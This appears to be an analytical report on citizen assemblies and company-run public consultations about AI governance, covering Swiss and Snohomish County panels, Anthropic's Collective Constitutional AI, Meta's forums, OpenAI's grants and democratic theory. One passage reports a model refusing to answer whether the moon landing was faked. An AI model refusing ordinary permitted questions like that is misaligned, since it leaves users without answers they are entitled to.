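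In a closing survey, 39 members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11 on average, which suggests that members did not feel pushed. They also reported a more favourable view of AI than at the start. That change could come from learning more about AI or from learning about it mostly from people who work on it, and only a panel with different speakers could show which.

EPFL said it would circulate the proposals and look for ways to bring them into political debate. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes them as a compass for policymakers. A university can do little more, because it cannot set up a federal office or levy a tax.

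### Snohomish County

The council of Snohomish County, a county of about 870,000 people north of Seattle, could act on its panel's advice. It voted 3–1 in July 2025 to hold the panel, at the suggestion of members Nate Nehring, a Republican, and Jared Mead, a Democrat. Articles about city officials who used ChatGPT to write speeches and answer residents' emails contributed to the choice of AI as the subject.

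Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, posted 15,000 invitations to a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish County and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. Each member received $500 and free childcare. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* gives the number of members as 40, but *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), from KNKX, a local radio station that followed the meetings, gives it as 29. The voting supports the lower figure, because one proposal failed with 79% of the vote, which matches 23 votes out of 29 but no number of votes out of 40.

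The members met over three weekends in May and June 2026. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, their task was to consider how the county should use AI to make services more effective and efficient. This assumed that the county would use it. Hillary Moralez, a member who had hoped to "basically just stop everything", came to see that this was not an option. Members learned that the county already had number-plate cameras and a tool that suggests questions to emergency call operators, and one asked why they were there at all.

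Speakers included academics from the University of Washington, company executives and Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway who, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, happened to be in town. No county employee spoke. Nehring had recommended sending IT staff, but the county's executive branch kept them away to protect the panel's independence. The Climate Change Committee, by contrast, had supplied many of its panel's speakers itself. Excluding staff left Snohomish's members freer, but they could not ask the people they were writing rules for how the tools worked in practice.

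A recommendation needed 80% of the votes. The members approved 35 out of more than 50, among them that:

- humans should always take final decisions;
- staff should disclose when they use AI to answer a resident's email;
- residents should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and have legal recourse if their data leaks;
- the county should set up a "human oversight board" of independent technical experts, residents and county employees.

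The board would classify each AI system by risk and plan its audits, so the members were asking for a small hybrid design. The proposal that got 79% was that AI should be a tool for employees and not replace a whole department or type of job. If all 29 members voted, it fell one vote short of 80%. It still reached the council, because the final report also lists proposals with between 50% and 80% of the vote as having "broad support".

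The sharpest complaint was about scope. Jessica Rhodes, a school behavioural specialist, said facilitators were "very dismissive" of concerns about the environmental effects of data centres and kept returning to the set question. Sanford (2026) reports in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* that Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, answered that the panel was there to guide the council on one specific question. Youngblood also told KNKX that facilitators had to keep the focus on what the county controls directly. Rhodes and a few others wrote a list of environmental recommendations in their own time. After some argument, the facilitators let them attach it as an appendix.

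Data centres turned out to be within the county's control. On 24 June, after the panel had finished, Snohomish County Council passed *Emergency Ordinance No. 26-026* (2026), a moratorium on data centres in the parts of the county outside its cities. The moratorium weakens the argument for keeping data centres off the agenda. The timing does not prove that the panel influenced the decision, and the ordinance presents it as a matter of land use.

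The panel presented its report to the council on 8 July. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) covered the council's reception of it. The council had agreed in advance to respond, and HeraldNet expected it to say which proposals it would carry out and why, in an editorial published before the panel met, *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). Mead thought the council would probably not adopt all the proposals, but said it would be a disappointment to "file them away". The proposals don't bind the county until the council adopts them. The promise to respond is still more than the Swiss or Belgian members had, and it resembles the "docking point" that campaigners want from the UN.

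### Thresholds, pauses and loss of control

None of these commissioners asked about the dangers of frontier AI. No panel considered when a developer should stop training a model, how much hacking ability makes a model too dangerous to release, or what to do if people lost control of a system. The closest any panel came was an argument in Snohomish County. KNKX reports that one group wanted the county to drop any AI system whose audited error rate was above 15%. Others thought this too lenient and preferred a limit nearer 5%. Some AI companies have also consulted the public in their own forums.

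People with no training in the subject debated this threshold sensibly, but they also ran into the problem of proof. If an audit of 100 cases found ten errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. The county would have to decide whether to keep using the system while it checked more cases.

A frontier threshold is harder to set in one important way, because the harms that worry frontier developers are rare or have never occurred. Auditors can count a county's wrong decisions, which happen often and get noticed, but members would have to set a frontier limit from experts' estimates, and the experts disagree. The British panels of 2019 do not show whether citizens could do this, because the organisers gave them each system's accuracy as a known figure.

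The Swiss case suggests that concern about these dangers does not by itself lead to proposals. In the questionnaire, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. In its opening statement, the panel called for limits on the decisions AI systems can take on their own, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master". Yet none of its proposals deals with the development of dangerous models. The introductory talk covered AI's history, how it works, the resources it needs and Swiss projects, so members may have heard little about loss of control. They may also have judged that Switzerland could do little about models built in California.

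That second reason would be a good one, and it also applies to the other commissioners. A county can switch off its own software but cannot halt a training run, so it was right not to ask about halting one. As a result, nobody has watched a panel advise a body that could block a frontier model while a company and its investors wait for the answer. Petit and Oleart found organisers managing the mood of a panel whose conclusions had no official force. The pressure on organisers would be much greater if the conclusions could cost a company billions.

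The existing panels were also slow. Snohomish County took eleven months to get from the council's vote to a list of recommendations. OpenAI took 25 days from its first warning about Astra to judging its safeguards sufficient for release. A panel that takes eleven months could set the rules for such a decision beforehand or review it later, but could not take part in it.

Secrecy would be another difficulty. Every panel described here could discuss its evidence openly, and in Snohomish County the meetings and materials were open to the public. The most useful evidence about a frontier model may include working attacks on software flaws that nobody has yet fixed. Panel members would need security clearance to see this evidence, which would exclude some of the people chosen by lottery. Without clearance, they would have to rely on a summary written by the experts whose judgement they were supposed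 to check.

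## Public input collected by AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all asked the public how their AI should behave. Each developer's own staff, sometimes with researchers they brought in, act as the expert body and also make the decision. Anthropic and Meta found participants through survey companies, while OpenAI left recruitment to the teams it funded. Neither Anthropic nor Meta drew people by lottery from the whole population, so their exercises were not sortition.

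### How 1,000 Americans' votes became a model's principles

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a list of written principles, which it calls a constitution. During training, a model writes two responses to a prompt, and a second model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices teach the first model which responses to prefer. Anthropic's employees wrote the original list. In 2023 they worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to influence technology, to find out what would happen if the public wrote one. Staff of both describe the process in a paper by Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), *Collective Constitutional AI*:

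1. The survey company PureSpectrum supplied 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region.
2. On Polis, an online platform, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements it judged irrelevant or impossible to carry out, which left 275.
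4. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and staff kept the statements that both groups supported most.
5. Staff merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
6. Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's principles and the other its own.

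The fourth step used a score called group-aware consensus:

*score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree*

A statement needed a score of 0.723 to pass. One that 86% of each group supported would score 0.74 and pass. If 95% of the larger group (708 people) but only 70% of the smaller one (386) agreed, overall support would still be 86%, but the score would be 0.665 and the statement would fail. A large minority could therefore block a statement, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. Thirty people with a shared objection could not block one unless the software happened to put them in a group of their own.

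Scoring the statements this way also excluded the hardest questions. A statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare both failed because the groups disagreed, and participants never met to look for a compromise. Huang and colleagues left the model to settle conflicts between the principles that passed.

### The choices staff made

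According to Anthropic's web post *Collective Constitutional AI*, staff admitted only people who had recently both discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because participants in pilots without this filter had submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But the other 42% had not, and the filter required more than having heard of it.

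Staff wrote 21 opening statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. They set the cut-off for including statements so that the public's list would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They removed the statement that AI should report illegal activity because the model, a chatbot in 2023, could not do so. An AI agent with access to email could do so now, so whether it should would be a question of values.

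Anthropic is unsure whether it should have removed duplicates, since keeping them might have reflected majority opinion better. It also thinks training both models on the same prompts was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. The process had no step for participants to review the reworded principles, whereas members of France's climate convention could reject such rewording.

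### What changed in the model

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than bad.

| Measure | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge and language test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
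| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine |
| Similarity to Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | Higher |

The human ratings are Elo scores, calculated from head-to-head comparisons as in chess. Anthropic's post reports no significant difference in either score, while Huang and colleagues call the gap in harmlessness "only just statistically significant". On the usual Elo scale, a 22-point gap would mean raters preferred Anthropic's version about 53% of the time, so the difference is small whether or not it is significant.

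The public's model matched political opinions less closely, probably because it more often declined to give one. It was more forthcoming on factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific consensus, while the other model refused to answer.

The fall in bias is the strongest result, and the large improvement on disability fits the public's concern with access. But the experiment compared only one public list with one staff list, so it cannot show that the public's involvement caused the improvement. Staff might have achieved the same result by adding a principle about disability themselves. No one directly measured how closely either model followed its principles.

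### Meta's Community Forums

Meta first ran a pilot on climate misinformation in 2022, with 257 people in five countries. In December 2022 it held a forum on bullying in virtual reality, which Meta says had 6,488 participants from 32 countries. It then held forums on generative AI, with 1,545 people in 2023 and 887 in 2024.

Meta's forums use Deliberative Polling, a method run by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants answer a questionnaire, spend a weekend in small online discussion groups and question sessions with experts, then answer the same questionnaire again. Unlike members of a citizen panel, they make no joint recommendations. Meta receives the questionnaire results as percentages, along with a summary of the discussions.

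*Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* reports that fourteen survey firms recruited social media users for the virtual reality forum. For the 2023 forum, the polling company YouGov used panels that people had chosen to join. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report that YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, of whom 5,476 expressed interest. Stanford's team invited 3,974 of them and 1,545 took part. Most of the rest formed a control group, which answered both questionnaires without deliberating.

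Chang and colleagues weighted the results by traits such as age, gender and education, and say the results apply to each country's whole population. That claim is too strong, because weighting cannot correct for whatever made people join a panel and spend a weekend taking part. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, yet that May, Pew reported that few Americans had tried ChatGPT.

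An advisory committee checked the briefing material and supplied many of the experts. Participants saw arguments for and against every proposal. But Meta chose the countries, and its staff worked with Stanford on the briefing material. The table shows how support for some proposals changed.

| Proposal | Where | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platform owners should have access to video from members-only virtual spaces | 32 countries, 2022 | 59% | 71% |
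| Platforms should remove members-only spaces with repeated bullying | 32 countries, 2022 | 39% | 43% |
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if users are not told | United States, 2023 | 44% | 34% |
| Chatbots should use past conversations if users are told and can delete them | Spain, 2023 | 75% | 88% |

On the third proposal, American participants' average support fell by 0.97 points on a scale from 0 to 10. It also fell by 0.37 points in the control group, so deliberation accounts for about 0.6 points of the drop. Across the four countries, 30 of 144 such comparisons with the control group were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about seven. Deliberation changed some opinions but had no measurable effect on support for most proposals.

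Of the participants in Meta's virtual reality forum, 79% were confident that the company would take the results seriously. Meta says that the forum contributed directly to one new tool, which automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. It also says that its forums "inform" its decisions and may take time to have an effect.

In November 2025 Stanford expanded the forum model to six companies, including Microsoft, Cohere and Meta but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In the forum, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing material. Participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if users had to approve each final action.

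### OpenAI's grants

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in democratically deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and publish a report by October. OpenAI suggested questions, such as when a chatbot may give medical advice, but allowed teams to write their own. It said that finding better methods mattered more than the answers, and that the results would not bind it, "at least for now". The call mentioned sortition only in a footnote, as one possible way to make decisions.

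OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises what ten grant winners, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants in 113 countries, learnt. Several teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI and therefore more supportive of what models do, and most had serious difficulty reaching people with poor internet access. One team produced guidelines that at least 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported, even on vaccine information. However, its sessions always included a few people who thought any restriction on a chatbot's answers was wrong, and the majority outvoted them.

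OpenAI then set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some passages where they did not. The survey affected current products more clearly than Anthropic's experiment did, but respondents were reacting to a text that OpenAI had already written.

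### Who writes the rules in 2026

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a small internal team wrote it with input from Claude and a few outside experts, but none from the public. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI still writes the Model Spec and treats public feedback as one source of revisions. Neither company has given an outside panel a vote on the text or a veto.

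The public may also have some influence through testing. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* claims that the project's evaluations of models affected how laboratories tuned them and planned releases in 2025. Even if they did, the laboratories decided what to do with the results.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | Meta's forums | OpenAI's grants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who framed the question? | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Meta | OpenAI and the grant teams |
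| Who chose the evidence? | Nobody; participants got instructions but no briefing on the issues | Meta and Stanford, with outside advisers | The grant teams |
| Who set the acceptable level of risk or cost? | Participants voted on principles, but nobody asked them about levels of risk | Meta, after seeing participants' ratings | OpenAI |
| Who took the final decision? | Anthropic | Meta | OpenAI |

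None of these exercises asked when a model is too dangerous to train or release. OpenAI limited its grants to model behaviour, and Huang and colleagues warn against treating their method as suitable for a company's governance decisions. Meta considers a topic suitable only if it affects a whole category of decisions rather than a single product, which would rule out asking whether to release a particular model.

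### Why the companies keep the decision

The companies' reasons are mostly that the methods are immature. Anthropic calls its findings very preliminary, and Huang and colleagues avoid claiming that 1,002 people represent the American public. Anthropic also doubts that its team could have trained the models without close help from the people who invented the technique. OpenAI describes public input as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it. Broxmeyer (2024), writing for Meta in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, stresses that other companies, researchers and governments can also use the published results.

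The doubts about sampling are a good reason not to let these particular participants bind a company, but a weak argument for leaving the choice to staff, who are far less representative. A lottery with good follow-up would address those doubts better. Engineers must do the training because it is technically difficult, but that is no reason why they must also approve the principles, which are in plain English.

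Landemore, who advised OpenAI's grant programme, argues that Anthropic's 2023 experiment proved that public input works and that the companies lack only the will to use it. She also says that OpenAI's programme never came close to matching the experiment's reach, and has appealed to the heads of all three companies to do more. The experiment did show that a company can collect principles from the public and train a working model on them. But it avoided the difficult cases by dropping whatever divided the participants, and Anthropic gave up little, since the resulting model was about as capable as the original. No company has yet promised to follow the public's answer when doing so would require a large sacrifice.

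OpenAI's own statements support the critics. In its 2023 call, OpenAI wrote that "no single individual, company, or even country should dictate these decisions" about how AI behaves, and that decisions on deploying the most powerful systems need strong public oversight. Three years later, OpenAI alone decided that Astra was safe enough to release.

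## Theory and experiments on legitimacy and quality

Most authorities that set up citizen panels keep them advisory, usually without a theory of why. Political theorists have tried to provide one. Hélène Landemore thinks a randomly chosen group can reason well enough to govern, while Cristina Lafont thinks the public should not defer blindly to a panel it did not choose. Thomas Christiano thinks citizens should set the aims and experts should find the means. Zeynep Pamuk wants citizens to scrutinise the experts' evidence. These theorists disagree mostly about normative legitimacy and decision quality. Survey experiments instead measure perceived legitimacy, or whether people accept the result.

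### Why a random group might reason well

Landemore (2013) makes the most ambitious case for sortition in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*. The argument builds on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which states that under certain conditions a random group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the best individual solvers. The best solvers tend to think alike, so they get stuck at the same point, which a more varied group can get past.

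In one of Landemore's illustrations, three members of the French parliament must pick a city to test a new programme. The first proposes Marseille (worth 7 out of 10). The second thinks Paris (8) is a better big city. The third points out that Paris is expensive and suggests Grenoble (9), which reminds the first that Caen (10) is also medium-sized and less polluted. The first member already knew about Caen but would not have thought of it without the others.

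The theorem has four conditions. The problem must be hard, and every member must be reasonably competent. Members must get stuck on different answers, so that the best answer is the only one at which all of them would stop. The group must also contain more than a handful of people, drawn from a large population. The model also assumes that members recognise a better proposal when someone makes it.

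Landemore gives the real example of a bridge in New Haven, Connecticut, where muggers kept attacking people. The police posted a car nearby, but the muggings resumed whenever it left. At a later meeting, somebody suggested lighting the bridge. A city technician explained that high-voltage equipment underneath made electric lights difficult, so another participant proposed solar lamps. The city's accountant said there was no money for them, and someone else suggested using federal stimulus funds. The city installed three lamps, and by November 2010 nobody had reported another mugging there.

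Landemore presents this as non-experts doing better than the experts, the police. But the technician and the accountant were also experts, and they ruled out the ideas that would have failed. The story is better evidence for a hybrid design than for a panel alone.

Landemore's argument fails on a question such as whether three flaws in a piece of software can be combined into a working attack. Most people have no starting proposal and cannot tell a specialist's right answer from a confident wrong one, so a hundred of them do no better than one, however varied they are. Landemore's conditions exclude this case, and the paper describes its argument as purely a priori. The conditions also exclude much of politics, because the argument assumes that members share a goal. Everyone in New Haven wanted fewer muggings, but people who disagree about how much delay a safer product is worth may never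 agree on which proposal is better.

The paper also treats sortition as a form of representation. Elections favour richer and better-educated candidates, and probably people with similar personalities, whereas a lottery reproduces the population's variety on a small scale. Landemore opposes giving extra seats to minority ways of thinking, because nobody can predict which problems a legislature will face. That reason does not apply to a panel that answers a single question. In 2001 the organisers of an Australian Deliberative Poll on the situation of Aboriginal people gave them far more places than their share of the population (under 3%), so that they would not be isolated.

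### How a briefing can reverse a majority

In Landemore's *Democratic Reason*, inclusive deliberation works together with majority rule. The classic argument for majorities is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose 101 people vote on a question that has a right answer, each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are:

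*chance that the majority is right = sum, for k from 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k)*

Here *p* is each member's chance of being right and C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of 101. On average about 61 members are right, ten more than a majority requires. That number typically varies by about five either way, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

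If the members all read a slanted briefing that lowers each one's chance of being right to 40%, only about 40 will be right on average. By the same arithmetic, the majority will probably be wrong.

| Members | Majority is right if each has a 60% chance | Majority is right if each has a 40% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A larger panel is more likely to vote the way its members lean. This is the main advantage of a large panel when the evidence is good, but when the evidence is bad it makes a wrong answer nearly certain, and an overwhelming vote makes that answer look proven.

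The briefing can do damage without swaying everyone. If it lowers 30 of the 101 members to a 40% chance of being right and leaves the rest at 60%, the majority is right about 80% of the time. If it lowers 50 members, the majority is right about half the time.

Adding members cannot make up for doubtful evidence either. If the briefing has a one-in-ten chance of being slanted, the panel of 101 is right about 88% of the time. A panel of ten thousand would be right 90% of the time, which is the limit for a panel of any size because all its members rely on the same briefing.

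Members of real panels talk to each other, which breaks the theorem's assumption that their errors are independent. Discussion can improve the result when one member spots a flaw in the briefing and tells the others, or worsen it when a confident speaker spreads a mistake. The 40% figure is also an assumption, since it is hard to measure how far a briefing shifts people away from the truth. The theorem does not cover questions without a right answer, such as how much risk is tolerable, but these judgements usually depend on facts that a briefing can distort, such as how likely an accident is. Whoever chooses the evidence can therefore determine the quality of the result, even if the lottery was perfect and every member votes freely.

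### Whether the public should defer to a panel

Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that citizen panels should not make binding decisions, even if they are well chosen and well informed. Supporters describe a panel as both a mirror, because random selection makes it resemble the public, and a filter, because learning and discussion improve its members' opinions. Lafont replies that the filter undermines the mirror, because members who have changed their minds no longer think as the public does and so cannot claim to speak for it.

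Each half of the case for panels is also open to objection on its own. If a panel deserves power because it decides well, a group of specialists might decide better, as might a panel that included foreigners or excluded biased citizens. The same reasoning would count against letting an uninformed public vote in elections. If a panel deserves power because it resembles the public, people on the losing side can object that its majority does not resemble them. Lafont points out that someone who trusts Oxfam's advice on poverty cannot also trust the opposite advice from the Chamber of Commerce. Such a person can read the panel's reasons to find out which side it took, but is then relying on their own judgement instead of the panel's.

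Lafont calls accepting the result without this check "blind deference". Some members of the French convention came close to asking for such deference when they opposed referendums because they thought the public would be less informed than they were.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, similarly warn against treating AI-written summaries of many people's opinions as binding decisions. They describe the result of a Deliberative Poll as a hypothetical public will, meaning what people would think if they had time to consider the matter, and want such results used as a compass. Revel works at Meta, which keeps the final decision after its own forums, but the argument does not depend on Meta's practice.

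Lafont does support panels with other purposes. An outvoted minority can use a panel's verdict to show that informed people came to share its view, and so reopen a debate. Campaigners can use one to press officials who ignore what the public already wants. A panel can also warn the public about a subject most people have not yet formed an opinion on. In each case the panel addresses other citizens, who remain free to disagree.

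Trial juries are a counterexample. In many countries a dozen people chosen largely by lot can send someone to prison, and the rest of the public defers to the verdict, mostly blindly, without hearing the evidence. Lafont could answer that a jury applies a law that elected legislators made and can change, and that a higher court may hear an appeal. This is a good answer, but it narrows the objection, which then counts heavily against a panel that writes the rules and much less against one that applies a published rule to a particular case.

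Lafont's *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), a reply to critics, distinguishes three kinds of blind deference: political, reflective and informational. The distinction helps because taking a doctor's word about a drug is different from having no way to remove the people who decide which drugs are legal. A citizen panel whose advice a parliament can reject requires much less deference than one whose decision is final.

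### Aims for citizens, means for experts

Christiano (2015) argues in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* that citizens can stay "in the driver's seat" if they choose society's aims and decide how to trade them off when they conflict. Experts, officials and politicians then have to pursue those aims faithfully. This is his answer to Plato, who thought that government needed a division of labour and that democracy could not provide one. Christiano thinks this division of labour is justified because people disagree deeply about values and there is no publicly accepted test of who knows more about them, so giving some people more say over aims would favour their interests. Communities of specialists do have their own standards for factual questions.

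For Christiano, the hard part is to make sure that the experts serve the citizens' aims. Four mechanisms could do this:

- **Solidarity:** people rely on parties and associations whose members share their concerns.
- **Overlapping knowledge:** some politicians and officials know enough science to check the specialists.
- **Competition:** rival groups have reason to expose each other's errors.
- **Sanctions:** experts who mislead people suffer for it.

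Christiano first thought it was enough that these mechanisms worked, whether or not citizens knew it. The philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija objected, and her article *The Division of epistemic labor in democracy* proposes adding more epistemic and political responsibility to the scheme. Christiano now agrees that citizens need reasonable grounds to be confident that experts are pursuing the citizens' aims. Citizens can have such grounds without understanding the science, because they can notice when an expert community raises the alarm.

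The French proposal to make people renovate badly insulated homes shows a problem with having citizens choose aims and experts choose means. The panel's members had agreed on the aim but objected to the penalties in the technical experts' draft. Christiano's scheme partly allows for this, because citizens may also set constraints on how experts pursue an aim. But the members discovered which constraints they cared about only when they read the draft. Dividing the work this way therefore works only if the draft goes back to the citizens, which makes the process slower and gives experts less freedom.

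For Christiano, the citizens who set aims are the whole electorate, acting through votes and parties. A panel that sets aims on their behalf needs a justification for standing in for them, which raises Lafont's objection again. In *Defending Democratic Participation Against Shortcuts* (2020), a reply to Christiano, Lafont treats the absence of blind deference as a minimum condition of self-government.

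### Citizens as judges of the evidence

Both of these positions leave the evidence to specialists. Pamuk (2022), in *Politics and expertise*, argues that earlier decisions about what to study limit the choices before experts give advice. Early in the Covid pandemic, influential models from Imperial College London and the American institute IHME focused on total deaths over a short period and left out the economic and social effects of lockdowns, such as domestic violence and missed childhood vaccinations. Governments could compare policies by deaths but had no comparable figures for these other effects. Pamuk wants the public to have more influence over research priorities and the power to withdraw funding from some very risky research.

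Pamuk has two main proposals for the advisory stage, according to Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024). Scientific committees should publish minority opinions, and governments should set up "science courts". Issues in Science and Technology's *Judging the Science* describes an early precedent for minority opinions. In 1801 the French government asked a committee of engineers to choose between two tunnel schemes for a canal. The engineers decided they were not qualified to choose and issued conflicting majority and minority opinions, which enraged Napoleon.

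The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed the science court in the 1960s and 1970s. Scientists on opposing sides would question each other before a panel of scientist judges, who would settle the facts and leave values to others. President Gerald Ford supported the idea, according to The Page 99 Test's *Zeynep Pamuk's "Politics and Expertise"* (2022). In an interview, Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), Pamuk keeps the confrontation but rejects the separation of facts from values. Her court would consider a policy question with two clear sides, such as whether a lockdown should be strict or looser. Scientists would defend each side and question each other, which would expose the weak points in their evidence. A randomly selected jury of citizens would then choose one side.

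Pamuk's main example is the American advice on masks. In early 2020 senior officials said unanimously that masks did not help, although scientists were arguing about the evidence in private. When the advice changed in April, people had less reason to trust it. Pamuk accepts that people who watch scientists disagree may stop listening to them, but thinks an overconfident consensus does more damage when it turns out to be wrong. A public argument would also show people where the disagreement ends, for example that nobody on either side calls vaccines useless.

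One of Pamuk's own examples also counts against her case for public scrutiny of experts. The Obama administration paused research on lethal pathogens, the government lifted the pause three years later, and Pamuk complains that there is hardly any record of the reasons. But scientists who argued in public about whether an experiment could make a virus more dangerous might have to describe how to do it. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* raises the same problem with panels that diagnose AI incidents, since the information members would need could be hazardous. A jury could still decide in public whether society should accept such research at all, but it could not scrutinise the most dangerous evidence, which is where Pamuk thinks experts most need watching.

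The two-sided format also has drawbacks. Somebody must decide which two positions deserve a hearing, and a weak position may gain respectability from getting half the time. The jury also cannot invent a third option. Members of the Climate Change Committee's panel in Birmingham preferred neither of the two packages they were offered, and most supported a combination.

### Whom people want to decide about AI

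None of these theories predicts what the public will accept. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses social media to show why good performance is not enough. Platforms gave billions of people new ways to speak and organise, yet many users came to doubt that a few companies should set the rules. Meta created an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews its content decisions, but better procedures do not justify Meta holding that power at all. Abiri draws on procedural justice research, which finds that people are more willing to accept decisions that go against them when authorities give reasons they can understand.

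Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran the largest recent experiment on AI regulation, surveying 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent compared pairs of invented proposals that varied at random in three ways: whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This random variation let the researchers measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

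Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. That gap was about four times as large as the preference for government over companies or for international over national rules. But in China the preference for safety was not statistically significant, and Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies. Highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety than other people did, and more on government control. Expert bodies recruit mainly from this group, so this finding supports asking people outside it about acceptable risk.

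Neither the experiment nor a survey by Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, offered a citizen panel as an option. The survey asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 how important oversight of the most capable AI systems was. On a scale up to 10, 78% chose 6 or more, and 48% chose 10. The survey then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The most common single answer was "none of the above", which Sargent and colleagues interpret as having no opinion, though some respondents may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list. Among those who chose some form of governance, more than half preferred a partnership, either between several countries or between government and companies. These answers suggest that people like shared control, but the question was about running AI systems rather than overseeing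 them.

Survey experiments outside AI have included citizen panels and experts among the choices. Italians who considered two divisive policies most wanted a referendum, but they also favoured consulting experts before Parliament decided. People in Northern Ireland generally supported letting a citizen panel settle disputes that had deadlocked politicians, even when they disagreed with its decision, although support was weaker among those with strong ideological views. These results give some backing to mixed arrangements, but none of the experiments tested a panel and an expert body sharing a decision on AI.

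### Whether losers accept the result

Almost anyone will accept a procedure that gives them what they want, so the useful test is how people react when they lose. In *Scaling up* (2022), every respondent read about a decision that went against their own view. The experiment varied whether a citizen panel had deliberated beforehand, whether the decision-makers followed its advice, and whether politicians or voters in a referendum made the final decision. Because every respondent lost, differences between the groups show the effect of the procedure.

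Germann's *Mini-publics, lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* reports a related preregistered experiment with 1,308 people. Involving a panel could substantially increase people's belief that the process was legitimate, in line with earlier research, but even small biases in the panel's composition mattered to respondents. Real panels usually have such biases. For example, the French members worried more about the environment than the public did, and the Swiss panel on AI had too few right-wing members. A government that publishes honest recruitment figures may therefore lose some of the acceptance it hoped to gain from the panel.

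People who take part in a panel may accept losing more easily than people who only hear the result. The National Civic League's *Why Even the “Losers” Embraced the Outcome* reports on a study by André Blais, Jean-François Daoust, Ruth Dassonneville and Patrick Fournier of a panel of about 100 people in June 2023. As its title indicates, members whose side lost still embraced the result. The National Civic League organises such panels and may favour such findings, but this one is plausible because the losing members had argued their case and heard the replies. The millions of people outside a panel have done neither, so their reaction matters more for a binding decision.

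*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) examines group decisions made with the help of AI tools. Participants gave interviews, voted or did both, depending on their version of the process. Their willingness to abide by the result depended less on whether they agreed with it than on whether it seemed justified and transparent. Some accepted it mainly because they could see how others had voted. Others wanted the vote totals, a sentence or two on why a proposal had failed, or an explanation of how the AI worked. One participant admitted that they accepted results they liked and questioned the legitimacy of those they didn't. These comments come from interviews, so they show why people accepted a result but not how common each reason was.

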